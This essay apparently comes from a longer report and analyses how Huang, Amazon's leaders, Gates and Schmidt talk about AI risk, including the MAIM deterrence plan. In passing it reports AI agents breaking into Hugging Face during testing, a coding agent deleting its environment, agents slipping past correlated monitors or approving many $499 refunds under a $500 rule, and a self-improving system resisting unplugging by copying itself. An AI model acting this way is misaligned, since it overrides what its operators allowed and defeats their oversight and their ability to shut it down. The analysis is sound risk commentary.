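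## Jensen Huang's argument that doom talk does harm

Huang agrees with Nadella that companies should contain their AI agents, and Nvidia sells a product for this. But he also thinks people who warn of catastrophe are doing damage, and he has said so more and more bluntly since 2025.

### From "almost everything" to "0% chance"

Huang's quarrel with Amodei began in June 2025, when Huang answered a question at a Paris trade show about Amodei's prediction that AI could replace half of entry-level office workers within five years. Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). He claimed Amodei believed AI was "so scary that only they should do it", meaning Anthropic. Huang wanted companies to work in the open, saying, "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe."

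Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he wanted a national transparency standard that would also cover his own company. That July, Amodei called the accusation "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). He was also angry at being called a doomer. His father had died in 2006 of an illness that became far more curable within four years, so he felt strongly about what AI could do for medicine. He also called the view that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense". Nvidia responded by complaining of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Regulatory capture means companies getting governments to write rules in their favour, and open-source models are ones anyone can download and adapt.

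By December 2025 Huang was talking about catastrophe as well as jobs. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI takeover was "extremely unlikely". When Rogan asked where AI would ultimately lead, Huang said "I'm not sure" and doubted that anybody knew, according to Ticong (2025), in *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*.

A month later he introduced the idea of "God AI", a single system that understands human language, genomes, proteins and physics "all supremely well". He supposed it would exist someday, on "biblical" or "galactic" timescales, but didn't see "any researchers having any reasonable ability to create God AI" (No Priors' *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble” Narrative* (2026)). He called the gloomy talk "extremely hurtful", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*, and said well-respected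 people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative". But he admitted that "a lot of very sensible things are being said" by the doomers, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*. Landymore, in *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*, points out that he gave no examples.

Huang has been less consistent about why people give these warnings. In January he said he couldn't guess. In March he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) that scaring people sometimes helps with fundraising and regulatory capture. In an interview reported at the start of May, he said people who predict an AI apocalypse are trying to help, but their predictions backfire. He blamed overconfidence among chief executives like himself: "you adopt a God complex, and before you know it you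 know everything" (Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*).

In July Huang called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and suggested that some companies wanted "regulations to their advantage", according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*. In September, the month President Trump phoned him on stage to call AI doomerism a hoax, Huang told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He called the leaders who were frightening the public "irresponsible" and said they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he didn't know what those were. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) reports that he also considered the predictions unscientific.

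Over about seven months, Huang went from calling an AI takeover "extremely unlikely" to calling it "complete nonsense". No discovery in 2026 seems to explain the change.

### Whether anyone can build "God AI"

Huang argues, roughly, that nobody knows how to build a system that could overpower everyone, so governments shouldn't make policy as though one were coming. He is right that no existing system understands language, molecules and physics supremely well. But a system can be dangerous without such broad ability, so Huang makes the danger look more distant than it may be by treating God AI as the threshold.

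His timescale is also hard to reconcile with his other forecasts. In the same podcast, he said he wouldn't be surprised if the cost of generating AI output fell by a factor of a billion in ten years, or about eightfold every year. Cheaper computing doesn't guarantee new abilities, but someone who expects costs to fall that far can't be very confident about what researchers will be unable to build.

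Huang also argued that if God AI were coming, people ought to "stop everything", because it would be smart enough to work around any policy. Many people who fear superintelligence would agree that laws would be useless against one that already existed, which is why they want laws passed before one is built.

Huang's better argument is about monitoring. He told Rogan that progress moves "a click ahead, not a galaxy ahead", so no system will suddenly outclass the rest and powerful AIs can check one another. In January he said that as AI gets cheaper, "millions of AIs" will monitor each one.

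Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaving agents. If six monitors make mistakes independently, only one misbehaving agent in a million will get past all six. But companies often build their models with similar data and methods, so the monitors may share a weakness. If 5% of misbehaving agents use a trick that fools every monitor, even a million monitors will miss those 5%, so the variety of the monitors matters more than their number.

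In September Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein that the doomers' track record was "literally horrible", according to Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026). His favourite example is Hinton, who said in 2016 that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary. AI did spread through radiology, but the number of radiologists rose. Huang says this happened because AI let hospitals treat more patients. The example is a fair criticism of a confident forecast about jobs, but weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

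Huang also often points out that people wanted to slow AI down two years ago and the world has not ended. But if the risk were 2% a year, the chance of getting through three years unharmed would be 94%, so even a worried person would expect a few quiet years.

Klein asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. Huang replied that it was "not grounded on science", and Hinton would probably not object, since he calls such figures a wild guess. Huang also told Klein "Enough predictions", but only days earlier he had himself predicted that the risk was zero. If the evidence is too thin to support 10%, it is also too thin to support zero, which is a much stronger claim. Perhaps Huang was only rounding down a tiny risk over the next four years, which would be more reasonable, but his prediction was still more extreme than Hinton's.

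### What fear costs

Huang has named several harms of frightening people about AI. He said in January that when "90% of the messaging" is about doom, people hesitate to invest in making AI safer and more useful. In the spring he worried that graduates would avoid software engineering just when the United States needed more engineers, and in September he worried that some young people would skip college. He told a G20 meeting that month that the "single worst outcome" for a country was to be left behind, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms*.

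There is little sign that fear has driven investors away. The largest technology companies' commitments had passed $3 trillion by October 2026, and Huang told the G20 that Nvidia would invest nearly $1 trillion in American infrastructure that year. When Stratechery asked in March what was limiting the industry, he said that supplies of power, chips and nearly everything else were tight: "You couldn't double anything, really." If builders couldn't get the electricity or the chips, more enthusiasm from investors wouldn't have produced many more data centres.

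Public hostility could slow construction, and Huang was worried about American polls showing that AI was becoming less popular. But people also dislike AI because of electricity bills, fake videos and threats to their jobs, so its falling popularity doesn't by itself show how much of the hostility comes from talk of extinction.

The evidence about careers is better. Gong and colleagues surveyed Canadian medical students and reported in 2019 that about one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice had ruled it out because they were anxious about AI. Huang could fairly cite this, since hospitals went on to need more radiologists.

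But the students were worried about their jobs, and Huang tends to treat such worries and the fear of extinction as one thing. According to Ma, he called it "ridiculous" to scare people with claims that AI will threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate half of entry-level jobs. A student who avoids programming because she expects AI to do it isn't reacting to predictions of extinction. Huang himself may have influenced her, since he told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that his industry's job was to make sure nobody had to program. Ma also cites data from the hiring site Indeed showing that demand for software engineers is rising. Discouraging people from the profession would therefore be harmful, but the data don't show that warnings about AI have discouraged anyone.

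Fear probably increases safety work. Many of Anthropic's founders reportedly left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its safety culture, and worry about catastrophe is a common reason for going into alignment research. Scribner reports that Huang himself has suggested that some people talk about doom to generate business for the cybersecurity industry. If they succeed, their talk brings money into safety.

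Nuclear power is a stronger historical example for Huang's case. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, fear of nuclear power led Germany to speed up the closure of its nuclear power stations and rely more on coal, which is more dangerous. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Too much fear of AI could similarly delay medicines that would save lives.

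Whether this comparison helps Huang depends on how safe AI is. If doom talk lowered the probability of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, which by Gowers's arithmetic is worth millions of lives, it could discourage a great many students and investors and still do more good than harm. If the risk is zero, doom talk can't reduce it, so nothing would offset the harm. Huang's claim that doom talk does harm overall therefore relies heavily on his claim that there is almost no danger, which is the weakest part of his case.

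### Who gains from new rules

Huang suspects that leading AI companies ask for regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Regulation can have that effect. If a law required safety audits that cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on audits, while a start-up with $5 million couldn't afford them.

But lawmakers can exempt small developers, and few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model. The transparency standard that Amodei wanted would require developers, including Anthropic, to publicly disclose their models' capabilities and risks. That should cost much less than an audit, and it would be an unlikely way to shut out competitors.

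In September Huang made a different accusation. "They're actually not asking for more laws," he told CBS, but "to be relieved of the laws we do have" (quoted in Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He may have meant competition law, which can forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down, or ordinary liability for damage. A bill that replaced liability with a few weak duties would indeed benefit AI companies. This is a good reason to read any bill carefully, but it doesn't show that the companies made up the danger.

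Huang told CBS that it "makes no sense" for the people building AI to claim that it could end the world, and concluded that they must have ulterior motives. But their position does make sense if they think someone else would otherwise build AI less carefully, which is how Anthropic has long justified its work. Amodei may be wrong about that, or flattering himself, without being dishonest.

Nvidia has its own commercial interest in this debate. In January Huang said that companies shouldn't ask governments to regulate other companies, because the intentions of those asking are "deeply conflicted". His rule still allows a company to lobby against regulation, and in the same interview he said that he spends a lot of time "educating policymakers" about the value of open source. Open-source models give thousands of companies a reason to buy computing power, much of it from Nvidia. In 2025 Anthropic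 also supported controls on chip exports, which would limit Nvidia's sales to China, so the two companies had a commercial dispute as well as a disagreement about safety.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, accuses Huang of making self-serving arguments, though not usually of making provably false claims. But self-interest doesn't explain everything. Huang was calling the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI irresponsible, and he might have avoided that if his motives were purely commercial, because both companies are important Nvidia customers.

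### Cars and actual harm

At the G20 meeting, Huang argued that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of "hypothetical, theoretical harm". He compared AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. He had used the same comparison in January, when he said the first part of a car's safety is that it "works as advertised" 99.999% of the time, and that someone using it as a missile was a lesser concern.

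Rules written too early can be foolish. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle and limited speeds in towns to two miles per hour. Parliament wrote the law for heavy steam engines, but a looser version applied to the first petrol cars until 1896.

Waiting for harm also did damage. By 1966, when Congress authorized federal safety standards for new cars, roughly 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads. Deaths per mile driven have since fallen by about three-quarters. Engineers made much of this possible, but the law made manufacturers adopt safety features that many buyers hadn't asked for.

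People could learn this way because each crash left nearly everyone in the world alive to study it. A reliability of 99.999% means one failure in 100,000 uses, which would be excellent for a chatbot whose failures are wrong answers but not reassuring if a single failure could permanently end human control. If developers carry out 100 large training runs, each with a 0.1% chance of producing a system that nobody can stop, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10%, and people couldn't use what they learned from that accident to prevent another.

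"Works as advertised" also leaves out misuse, since a model that helps a terrorist design a virus may be working perfectly.

Governments usually do regulate theoretical harm when one failure could be disastrous. They require nuclear reactor designers to plan for accidents that have never happened. Even car makers crash-test new models to find dangers before customers are killed. The car analogy fits AI products that fail often and mildly, but not the kind of accident that doomers warn about.

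Some of the harm already counts as actual by Huang's own standard. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Nvidia thinks that better confinement could have stopped them. A law requiring labs to confine their models during tests would therefore address something that has already happened. Hong reports that Huang would rather rely on engineering and existing laws before lawmakers write new ones for AI. But existing laws hadn't made the labs use adequate confinement.

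### How much risk Huang accepts

Huang accepts that AI can go wrong. He told CBS that safety was "paramount" and that concerns about it were legitimate. "If we're compromising safety, that can't happen," he said. Taken seriously, his rule that development should go fast "but not faster than we should" commits him to slowing down whenever safety falls behind, which is close to what Amodei was asking for that month. They disagree about whether safety has fallen behind, and Huang's rule doesn't specify how to judge that.

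On September 28, 2026, Nvidia released its Open Agent Safety Platform, which includes OpenShell and Sentry. NVIDIA (2026) describes the platform as a safety layer "spanning software and hardware". The company says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to escape, and because Sentry runs on Nvidia's chips, the platform also helps to sell them.

In the press release, which Hong quotes, Huang said that AI's potential would "only be realized if we solve AI safety". This implies that AI safety is still unsolved, which is a more serious admission than anything he told CBS.

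Huang is a borderline case among these executives. He agrees with the others that companies should build safeguards and keep going, but disagrees about what could go wrong. Hassabis considers the risk of extinction "non-zero", and Suleyman has met nobody who can explain how to keep an unlimited superintelligence safe. The dangers Huang takes seriously are faulty products, agents that exceed their authority, and countries that adopt AI too slowly. In December 2025, when he called a takeover "extremely unlikely", he still allowed for a small risk of catastrophe and arguably belonged with the others. He later ruled that risk out by calling the idea "complete nonsense". He could rejoin them by treating the risk as small instead of zero, without changing his mind about jobs, open source or regulation.

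## What Amazon's leaders say and leave unsaid

Huang thinks talk of extinction does harm, but Bezos told Fridman in December 2023 that it was "a valid debate" (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*). Bezos also said that humans have many other ways to make themselves extinct, and he thought the people who worried most about AI overlooked how it could help prevent those. He considered the new tools "much more likely to help us and save us" than to destroy us.

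Taken literally, this allows for a very high p(doom). An AI with a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of curing most diseases would be much more likely to help than to destroy, but few people would want to switch it on.

Bezos may have meant that AI would reduce the risk of extinction by more than it added, the comparison Fridman put to Pichai 18 months later. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that AI had a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and his estimates for all other risks add up to about 9%. By those estimates, AI would add more risk than it removed even if it eliminated all the others. If the risk from AI were only 1%, it would have to remove about a ninth of the other risk to offset its own. Bezos gave no figures, so his optimism could rest on a low estimate of the risk from AI or a high estimate of the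 other risks.

Two of his other remarks that day support the people he was answering. He said that engineers know exactly how a Boeing 787 behaves, whereas language models are more like discoveries and "We're constantly getting surprised by their capabilities". After praising the film *Oppenheimer*, he also said that humans aren't mature enough to handle technologies like nuclear weapons. Together, these remarks sound like a reason for alarm, because they suggest that humans are too immature to handle a powerful technology that surprises even its makers.

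He replied, in part, that "a lot of things would have to happen" before AI had agency of its own, and that people would get better medicines and tools in the meantime. His point about timing was easier to believe in 2023 than after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. He also warned that specialized AI could be very bad for humanity because it could make terribly destructive weapons. That warning now applies to his own start-up, since a system that designs valves and radios in hours might also design parts for weapons.

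By October 2025, Jeff Bezos was talking about a milder danger. He told a technology conference in Turin that AI was in an "industrial bubble", in which investors lose money but society keeps the inventions.

### Jassy's more urgent worries

Jassy discussed the risks of AI with the investor Ben Horowitz on the *a16z Show* on October 23, 2026. According to the edited Chinese version in 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), he considered cybersecurity a more pressing threat than exotic scenarios in which AI destroys humanity. Models are finding large numbers of software flaws that people had missed. He thought companies could not defend themselves unless AI agents could repair their code and deploy it within minutes.

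He may well be right about the urgency, but urgency is different from importance. A burst pipe is more urgent than heart disease.

His remedy also makes the exotic scenario a little more plausible. If agents rewrite and release code within minutes, nobody has time to review it. A company would be giving its agents the kind of access that someone worried about loss of control would want to withhold.

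Jassy has been more open about jobs. In a June 2025 memo, he told staff that AI would reduce Amazon's corporate workforce over the next few years. Amazon announced 14,000 layoffs that October, according to *AWS CEO Matt Garman Wants to Reassert Amazon’s Cloud Dominance*, although Jassy attributed them mainly to the company's culture. He told Horowitz that six engineers had taken 76 days to rebuild the software that runs models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, and that this would once have taken 40 people a year, or about 30 times as much labour. Jassy presented this as a productivity gain, but it is also an example of AI speeding up work on AI, which makes Suleyman nervous.

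The same month, Jassy said of AI that young people couldn't "wish it away" and would still need their own judgment (Fore (2026), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says young people can’t run away from AI*). Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, is more reassuring about their prospects. He called replacing junior employees with AI "one of the dumbest ideas" (Rogelberg (2025), in *AWS CEO says replacing young employees with AI*). Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* describes his plans to recruit more of them.

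Investors mostly want to know whether Amazon is building too much. Amazon expects about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 and significantly more in 2027 (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 2026). Jassy answered that Amazon had already sold its computing capacity for 2026, nearly all of it for 2027 and much of it for 2028. He added that Amazon has to start buildings about two years ahead but orders servers only a few months ahead, so it could stop buying servers if demand fell (华尔街见闻, *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求*, 2026). Amazon would still have to pay for the buildings. But Jassy seemed more worried about building too little, because a country such as China might then take the lead and set the rules.

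Jassy also doesn't expect one AI company to dominate. On the October earnings call, he predicted that within two to three years six to eight models would each be able to handle at least 95% of workloads. "There is not one tool to rule the world," he said (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Nadella was much less sure of this by November. If Jassy is right, concentration of power is less of a danger, but more developers would have to consent to any agreement to slow down. His forecast also suits Amazon, whose Bedrock service sells access to competing models.

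### Garman's case for better engineering

In a blog post about AI safety published on November 23, 2026, Garman argued that companies should build systems in which "outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them" (Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*). He wanted developers to stress-test their controls and monitor their models continuously. He wrote that an agent should never have more permissions than the person operating it, and should often have far fewer.

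This is containment in Suleyman's sense, since it doesn't depend on the model's aims. It also answers Bezos's point about surprises, because engineers who can't predict what a model will do can still design the system around it.

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had interrupted an AWS service for 13 hours the previous December by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions, not the AI. If Amazon is right, the episode supports Garman's advice, though it also shows that a company can fail to follow a rule it knows.

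Garman wrote that nobody relies on an emergency brake as their main protection on the road. Nadella had called for an emergency brake for AI six weeks earlier, but only as one of seven principles, so the two men mostly agree.

They may disagree more about tone. Garman warned that "hype" about AI safety could distract leaders from building better software, and Moore (2026) reports in *'Get the foundation right'* that Garman urged companies to be bold in using AI. Bensinger's account adds that this "might include halting production of new models", even while others release poorly tested ones. It is unclear whether Garman meant that responsible engineering might require a halt, which would be a major concession to the people who want to slow down, or that a halt would be one of the distractions, which would reject their view.

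A week later, at Amazon's annual cloud conference, he said that customers were holding back from using agents because they didn't trust them. An agent with a 0.1% error rate would complete 1,000 steps correctly only about 35% of the time, according to a quote in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026). The figure is closer to 37% if errors are independent. To have a 99% chance of completing all 1,000 steps correctly, the agent could average only about one error per 100,000 steps.

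Garman didn't think having a second agent check the first was the answer, which puts him at odds with Huang's idea of millions of monitors. AWS's product, Greenlight, instead uses automated reasoning, in which software proves mathematically that a proposed action obeys a written rule. But the proof doesn't show that the rule covers everything it should. If a company forbids refunds above $500, an agent could still approve a thousand refunds of $499. A more inventive agent is more likely to find an action that nobody thought to forbid.

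AFP's *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026) describes these safeguards as part of Amazon's attempt to win business customers while Microsoft and Google close the gap. Amazon loses sales when its agents are unreliable, and it can sell a remedy. A cloud company has much less commercial reason to bring up extinction, because no customer can buy protection from it.

### The statement on slowing down

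Amazon took no public position on pacing until September 17, 2026, five days after Amodei called for it, according to *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (李, 2026). By then the heads of several rival developers had supported him. Amazon's response came from a spokesperson, not from Jassy. "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety," the spokesperson told Reuters (*Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards*, 2026). The spokesperson said that companies should release models when they are ready and safe, but Amazon did not call for a slowdown.

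In the fuller version of its statement, reported in IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026), Amazon said that AI models require rigorous testing and strong safeguards, and that there would be risks if the industry didn't work together on this. It expected companies to work with governments on suitable protections, but didn't specify the risks.

A rule about releasing models leaves out much of what worried Amodei, because pacing also covers models that developers are still testing. OpenAI was still testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face.

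Amazon accepted that one careful company isn't enough. If safety requires everyone to test properly, someone has to deal with developers who refuse, and Amazon suggested only cooperation with government. It could have supported mandatory tests without supporting a slowdown.

### Amazon's stake in Anthropic

Amazon is unusual in working at nearly every level of the AI business. Its AGI group develops the Nova models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude. AWS rents Anthropic the computers it uses to train Claude, and also sells Claude to AWS customers and keeps a fee. Amazon also owns a large part of Anthropic, whose chief executive said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly".

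When Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it, worth about $161 billion at the offer price (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Amazon had invested about $18 billion, so its investment had grown almost ninefold on paper. It also has notes that would raise its share to 23.6% if it converted them all, but it can convert them only while it owns no more than 12%. Its shares carry no votes, so it can't order Anthropic to speed up or slow down.

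Amazon has other kinds of influence. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers might put their own computing needs first, and describes the conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Amazon could presumably also use its contracts to reduce risk, for example by requiring developers to confine their models when testing them on its computers.

A slowdown would threaten some of Amazon's financial interests in AI more than others. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, equal to about 19% of AWS's $578 billion backlog of orders. It would still owe that money if it trained fewer models and didn't use the computers. Customers are queuing for capacity, so Amazon could probably also rent out some of the computers that a slower AI industry left idle. The value of its shares is more exposed, as is Jassy's hope that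 AWS will pass $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years.

Amazon's purchase of a seventh of Anthropic is a bet that the company will make money if things go well, so it doesn't show that Amazon's leaders think Amodei is wrong about the danger. An investor can ignore extinction when deciding what to pay, because shares are worth something only if people survive to trade them.

### How to read silence

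Jassy has heard of the extinction scenario, since he ranked it below cybersecurity, but the ranking doesn't show how likely he thinks it is. His silence about that is informative only if someone who was worried would have been more likely to speak.

Suppose an executive who takes extinction seriously would mention it in 30% of interviews, and one who dismisses it would mention it in 10%, if only to mock it. One interview without a mention is then weak evidence of dismissal, because the worried executive would also leave it out 70% of the time, compared with 90% for the other. Ten such interviews in a row would multiply the odds that the executive is dismissive rather than worried by about 12. But if lawyers had told both executives to avoid the subject, even a hundred interviews without a mention would not help us tell which was which.

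Legal caution is a plausible reason for what Jassy leaves unsaid, since a remark by the head of a public company about products that could kill everyone might turn up in a lawsuit. It can't be the whole explanation, because Hassabis and Suleyman also work for public companies and speak quite freely about catastrophe. Amazon itself mentions severe harm in its Frontier Model Safety Framework, which is meant to keep its models from exposing abilities with "the potential to create severe risks".

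He may also get fewer questions about it. Interviewers ask Hassabis about extinction because he spent years running a leading AI lab, while few people regard Nova as a rival to the best models. Analysts on earnings calls want to know about spending and growth. Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI companies and campaigns against strict regulation of them, was also unlikely to press him.

Jassy's remark about exotic scenarios could reflect indifference, or a belief that the danger is real but other people are better placed to deal with it. Indifference fits Bezos less well, at least in 2023, when he brought up extinction himself.

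Amazon's leaders might think the companies whose models they sell will handle the danger. Anthropic employs many safety researchers, and a cloud provider could reasonably defer to them on how to test Claude. But Anthropic's chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down, and Amazon chose not to join him.

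## Eric Schmidt and Bill Gates on manageable risk

Gates and Schmidt, unlike Jassy and Garman, gave up running their companies long ago, so they have had more freedom to discuss the dangers of AI, and both have done so at length. Both think people can manage those dangers, but Gates expects society to adapt, while Schmidt relies on governments threatening one another.

### Gates's essay of July 2023

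In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, Gates asked what would happen if a future AI "decides it doesn't need humans anymore". He wrote that an AI that could learn any subject might adopt goals that conflict with humanity's, but that worrying about this shouldn't come at the expense of more immediate problems. The word "manageable" in his title therefore applies mainly to those immediate problems. Fortune (2023) nonetheless reported that he was dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity, although six weeks earlier he had signed the same statement on extinction as Hassabis.

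*What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI* (Henshall, 2023) lists the five risks Gates discussed: deepfakes and misinformation, cyberattacks, lost jobs, biased or invented answers, and harm to students' learning. For most of them, Gates found an earlier problem that people had coped with. People had learned to distrust emails promising a fortune, so he thought they could learn to distrust fake videos, with software to help spot them. Office workers had adapted to the personal computer, and schools to the pocket calculator. Teachers could ask pupils to criticize an essay written by AI. He expected developers to reduce biased and invented answers by training models better.

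Gates mentioned biological weapons only briefly, while discussing cyberattacks. He argued that AI helps criminals find flaws in software but also helps defenders fix them, and that pausing AI would be a mistake because criminals wouldn't pause. This argument is less convincing for frontier models, because criminals rarely train their own, so a pause by the leading companies would also hold back the tools that criminals get. Gates suggested a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most dangerous uses.

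Gates's main precedent was the car. After the first crashes, people introduced speed limits, seat belts and driving licences rather than banning cars. Huang draws the opposite lesson from cars, but both men's comparisons suit deepfakes and school essays much better than an engineered virus. Gates said the best reason for confidence was that "we have done it before", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Calls AI's Risks 'Real But Manageable'* (2023).

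### From cars to Covid-19

In 2023 Gates thought AI would affect work about as much as the personal computer did, and less dramatically than the Industrial Revolution. By February 2025 he expected much larger changes, telling the television host Jimmy Fallon that within a decade the world wouldn't need humans "for most things".

In his annual letter of January 9, 2026, Gates went further, writing that AI would change society more than anything else humans have created (Pringle, 2026) and that there was "no upper limit" on how intelligent it would become (GeekWire). Shein (2026), in *Bill Gates*, reports that Gates was still an optimist, but "with footnotes". These included bad actors and disruption to the job market.

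Biological attack, which he had earlier mentioned only in passing, had therefore become his biggest worry. He now thought a small group using open-source AI to design a biological weapon was a greater danger than a natural pandemic. He was also more worried about jobs, and suggested that societies might shorten the working week or keep AI out of some kinds of work. Deepfakes, bias and schooling were no longer among his main worries.

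In 2023 Gates was confident because people had managed earlier dangers. By 2026 his chief example was the danger of a pandemic, which they had managed badly, and he compared his new warning to his 2015 warning that the world wasn't ready for one. He still believed that people could do better if they started in time, but that is a weaker claim than "we have done it before".

If AI has no upper limit, as Gates forecast, the question he put off in 2023 about a system with its own goals is closer than it was. Yet his list of dangers gave priority to what people might do with AI over whether they could control it.

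### Schmidt's advice to pull the plug

In *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, Gardels interviewed Schmidt in May 2024 about when people should stop an AI system. Schmidt expected models to work through thousand-step problems, agents to test their own hypotheses, and programs to write software on request. The agents would then begin to cooperate, perhaps in a language people couldn't understand. "That's the limit, in my view," he said, and he suggested unplugging the computers at that point. He expected these developments within five years.

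Schmidt was also worried about misuse, and said he liked to remind the optimists in his industry that "there are evil people". The inventors of facial recognition hadn't meant it for controlling the Uyghurs in China, but that is one of its uses. He was especially concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they reach hostile governments as soon as a company releases them. Gates thought people could learn to cope with deepfakes, but Schmidt considered the problem "largely unsolvable" because fakes cost almost nothing to make.

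Schmidt was much less worried about the leading Western companies. He said that as long as they were well run, with shareholders and lawsuits to worry about, "all that will be fine". The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against this, as it is against Nadella's argument about liability.

By December 2024 Schmidt was using a different trigger, telling ABC News that "when the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). The interviewer, George Stephanopoulos, suggested that such a system might be able to resist (Fox Business, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*). Schmidt replied that somebody had better have a "hand on the plug".

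This doesn't answer Stephanopoulos, because unplugging a system won't stop it if it has already copied itself elsewhere. As with Nadella's emergency brake, the person in charge may also hesitate, especially if shutting down a self-improving model would give a rival the lead. Schmidt did say that technologists "should not be the only ones making these decisions".

### *Superintelligence Strategy*

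Three months later, Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. The paper treats AI as a problem of national security and sets out a plan in which a foreign government might shut down an AI project (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025).

Schmidt and his co-authors are most afraid of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the work of developing better AI. In their example, a company makes 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. If people started a recursion at full speed, they write, losing control would be "highly likely and the default". Without intervention, then, they see a far higher risk than any Gates has described. But they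 think governments can stop one another from starting a recursion, so they reject the "doomer" view that calamity is certain. They also reject the "ostrich" habit of ignoring the problem.

They call the means of doing so *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. It works like this:

1. A government discovers that a rival is trying to build a superintelligence before anyone else.
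2. It sees a threat to its survival either way. If the rival keeps control of the system, it could dominate every other country. If it loses control, everyone is in danger.
3. It threatens to disable the project. It could begin with spying and hidden sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and in the last resort bomb it.
4. The rival can't protect the project well enough. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it.
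5. The rival expects to lose its investment, so it doesn't make the attempt.

Every major power faces the same threat, so none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument requires only mutual suspicion. It relies on the same fear of a rival's AI that undermines Pichai's hope that fear will unite people.

They use the same reasoning against a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a commission advising the US Congress recommended in 2024. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, reports their warning that it could backfire, because satellites would easily spot the site and China would be unlikely to wait quietly for the result. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the pause and nobody could check that the others were complying.

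They don't expect the standoff to last for ever. It should give countries a reason to accept inspections, since rivals are less likely to sabotage an open project. Eventually, they hope, countries could supervise a slow recursion together, share the benefits and keep the risk very low. Their standard comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that leaders in a race would accept a risk of 10% or more, which is over 33,000 times higher.

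### How certain the threat has to be

A short calculation shows what deterrence requires. Let *G* be what a government would gain from sole control of superintelligence, *L* what it would lose if rivals disabled its project, and *d* the probability that they would succeed. A government that cares only about its own advantage will make the attempt if:

(1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*

This is true whenever *d* is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, a threat with more than a 50% chance of success is enough of a deterrent. But Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, which suggests that the gain would be much larger than the loss. If it is nine times larger, rivals need more than a 90% chance of disabling the project. Otherwise they have to threaten something worse than a ruined data centre, which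 makes war more likely.

A government that believed it would probably lose control of the system would see less to gain, so a weaker threat would deter it. Warnings about loss of control therefore help deterrence, provided the leaders tempted to race believe them.

### Detection, escalation and thresholds

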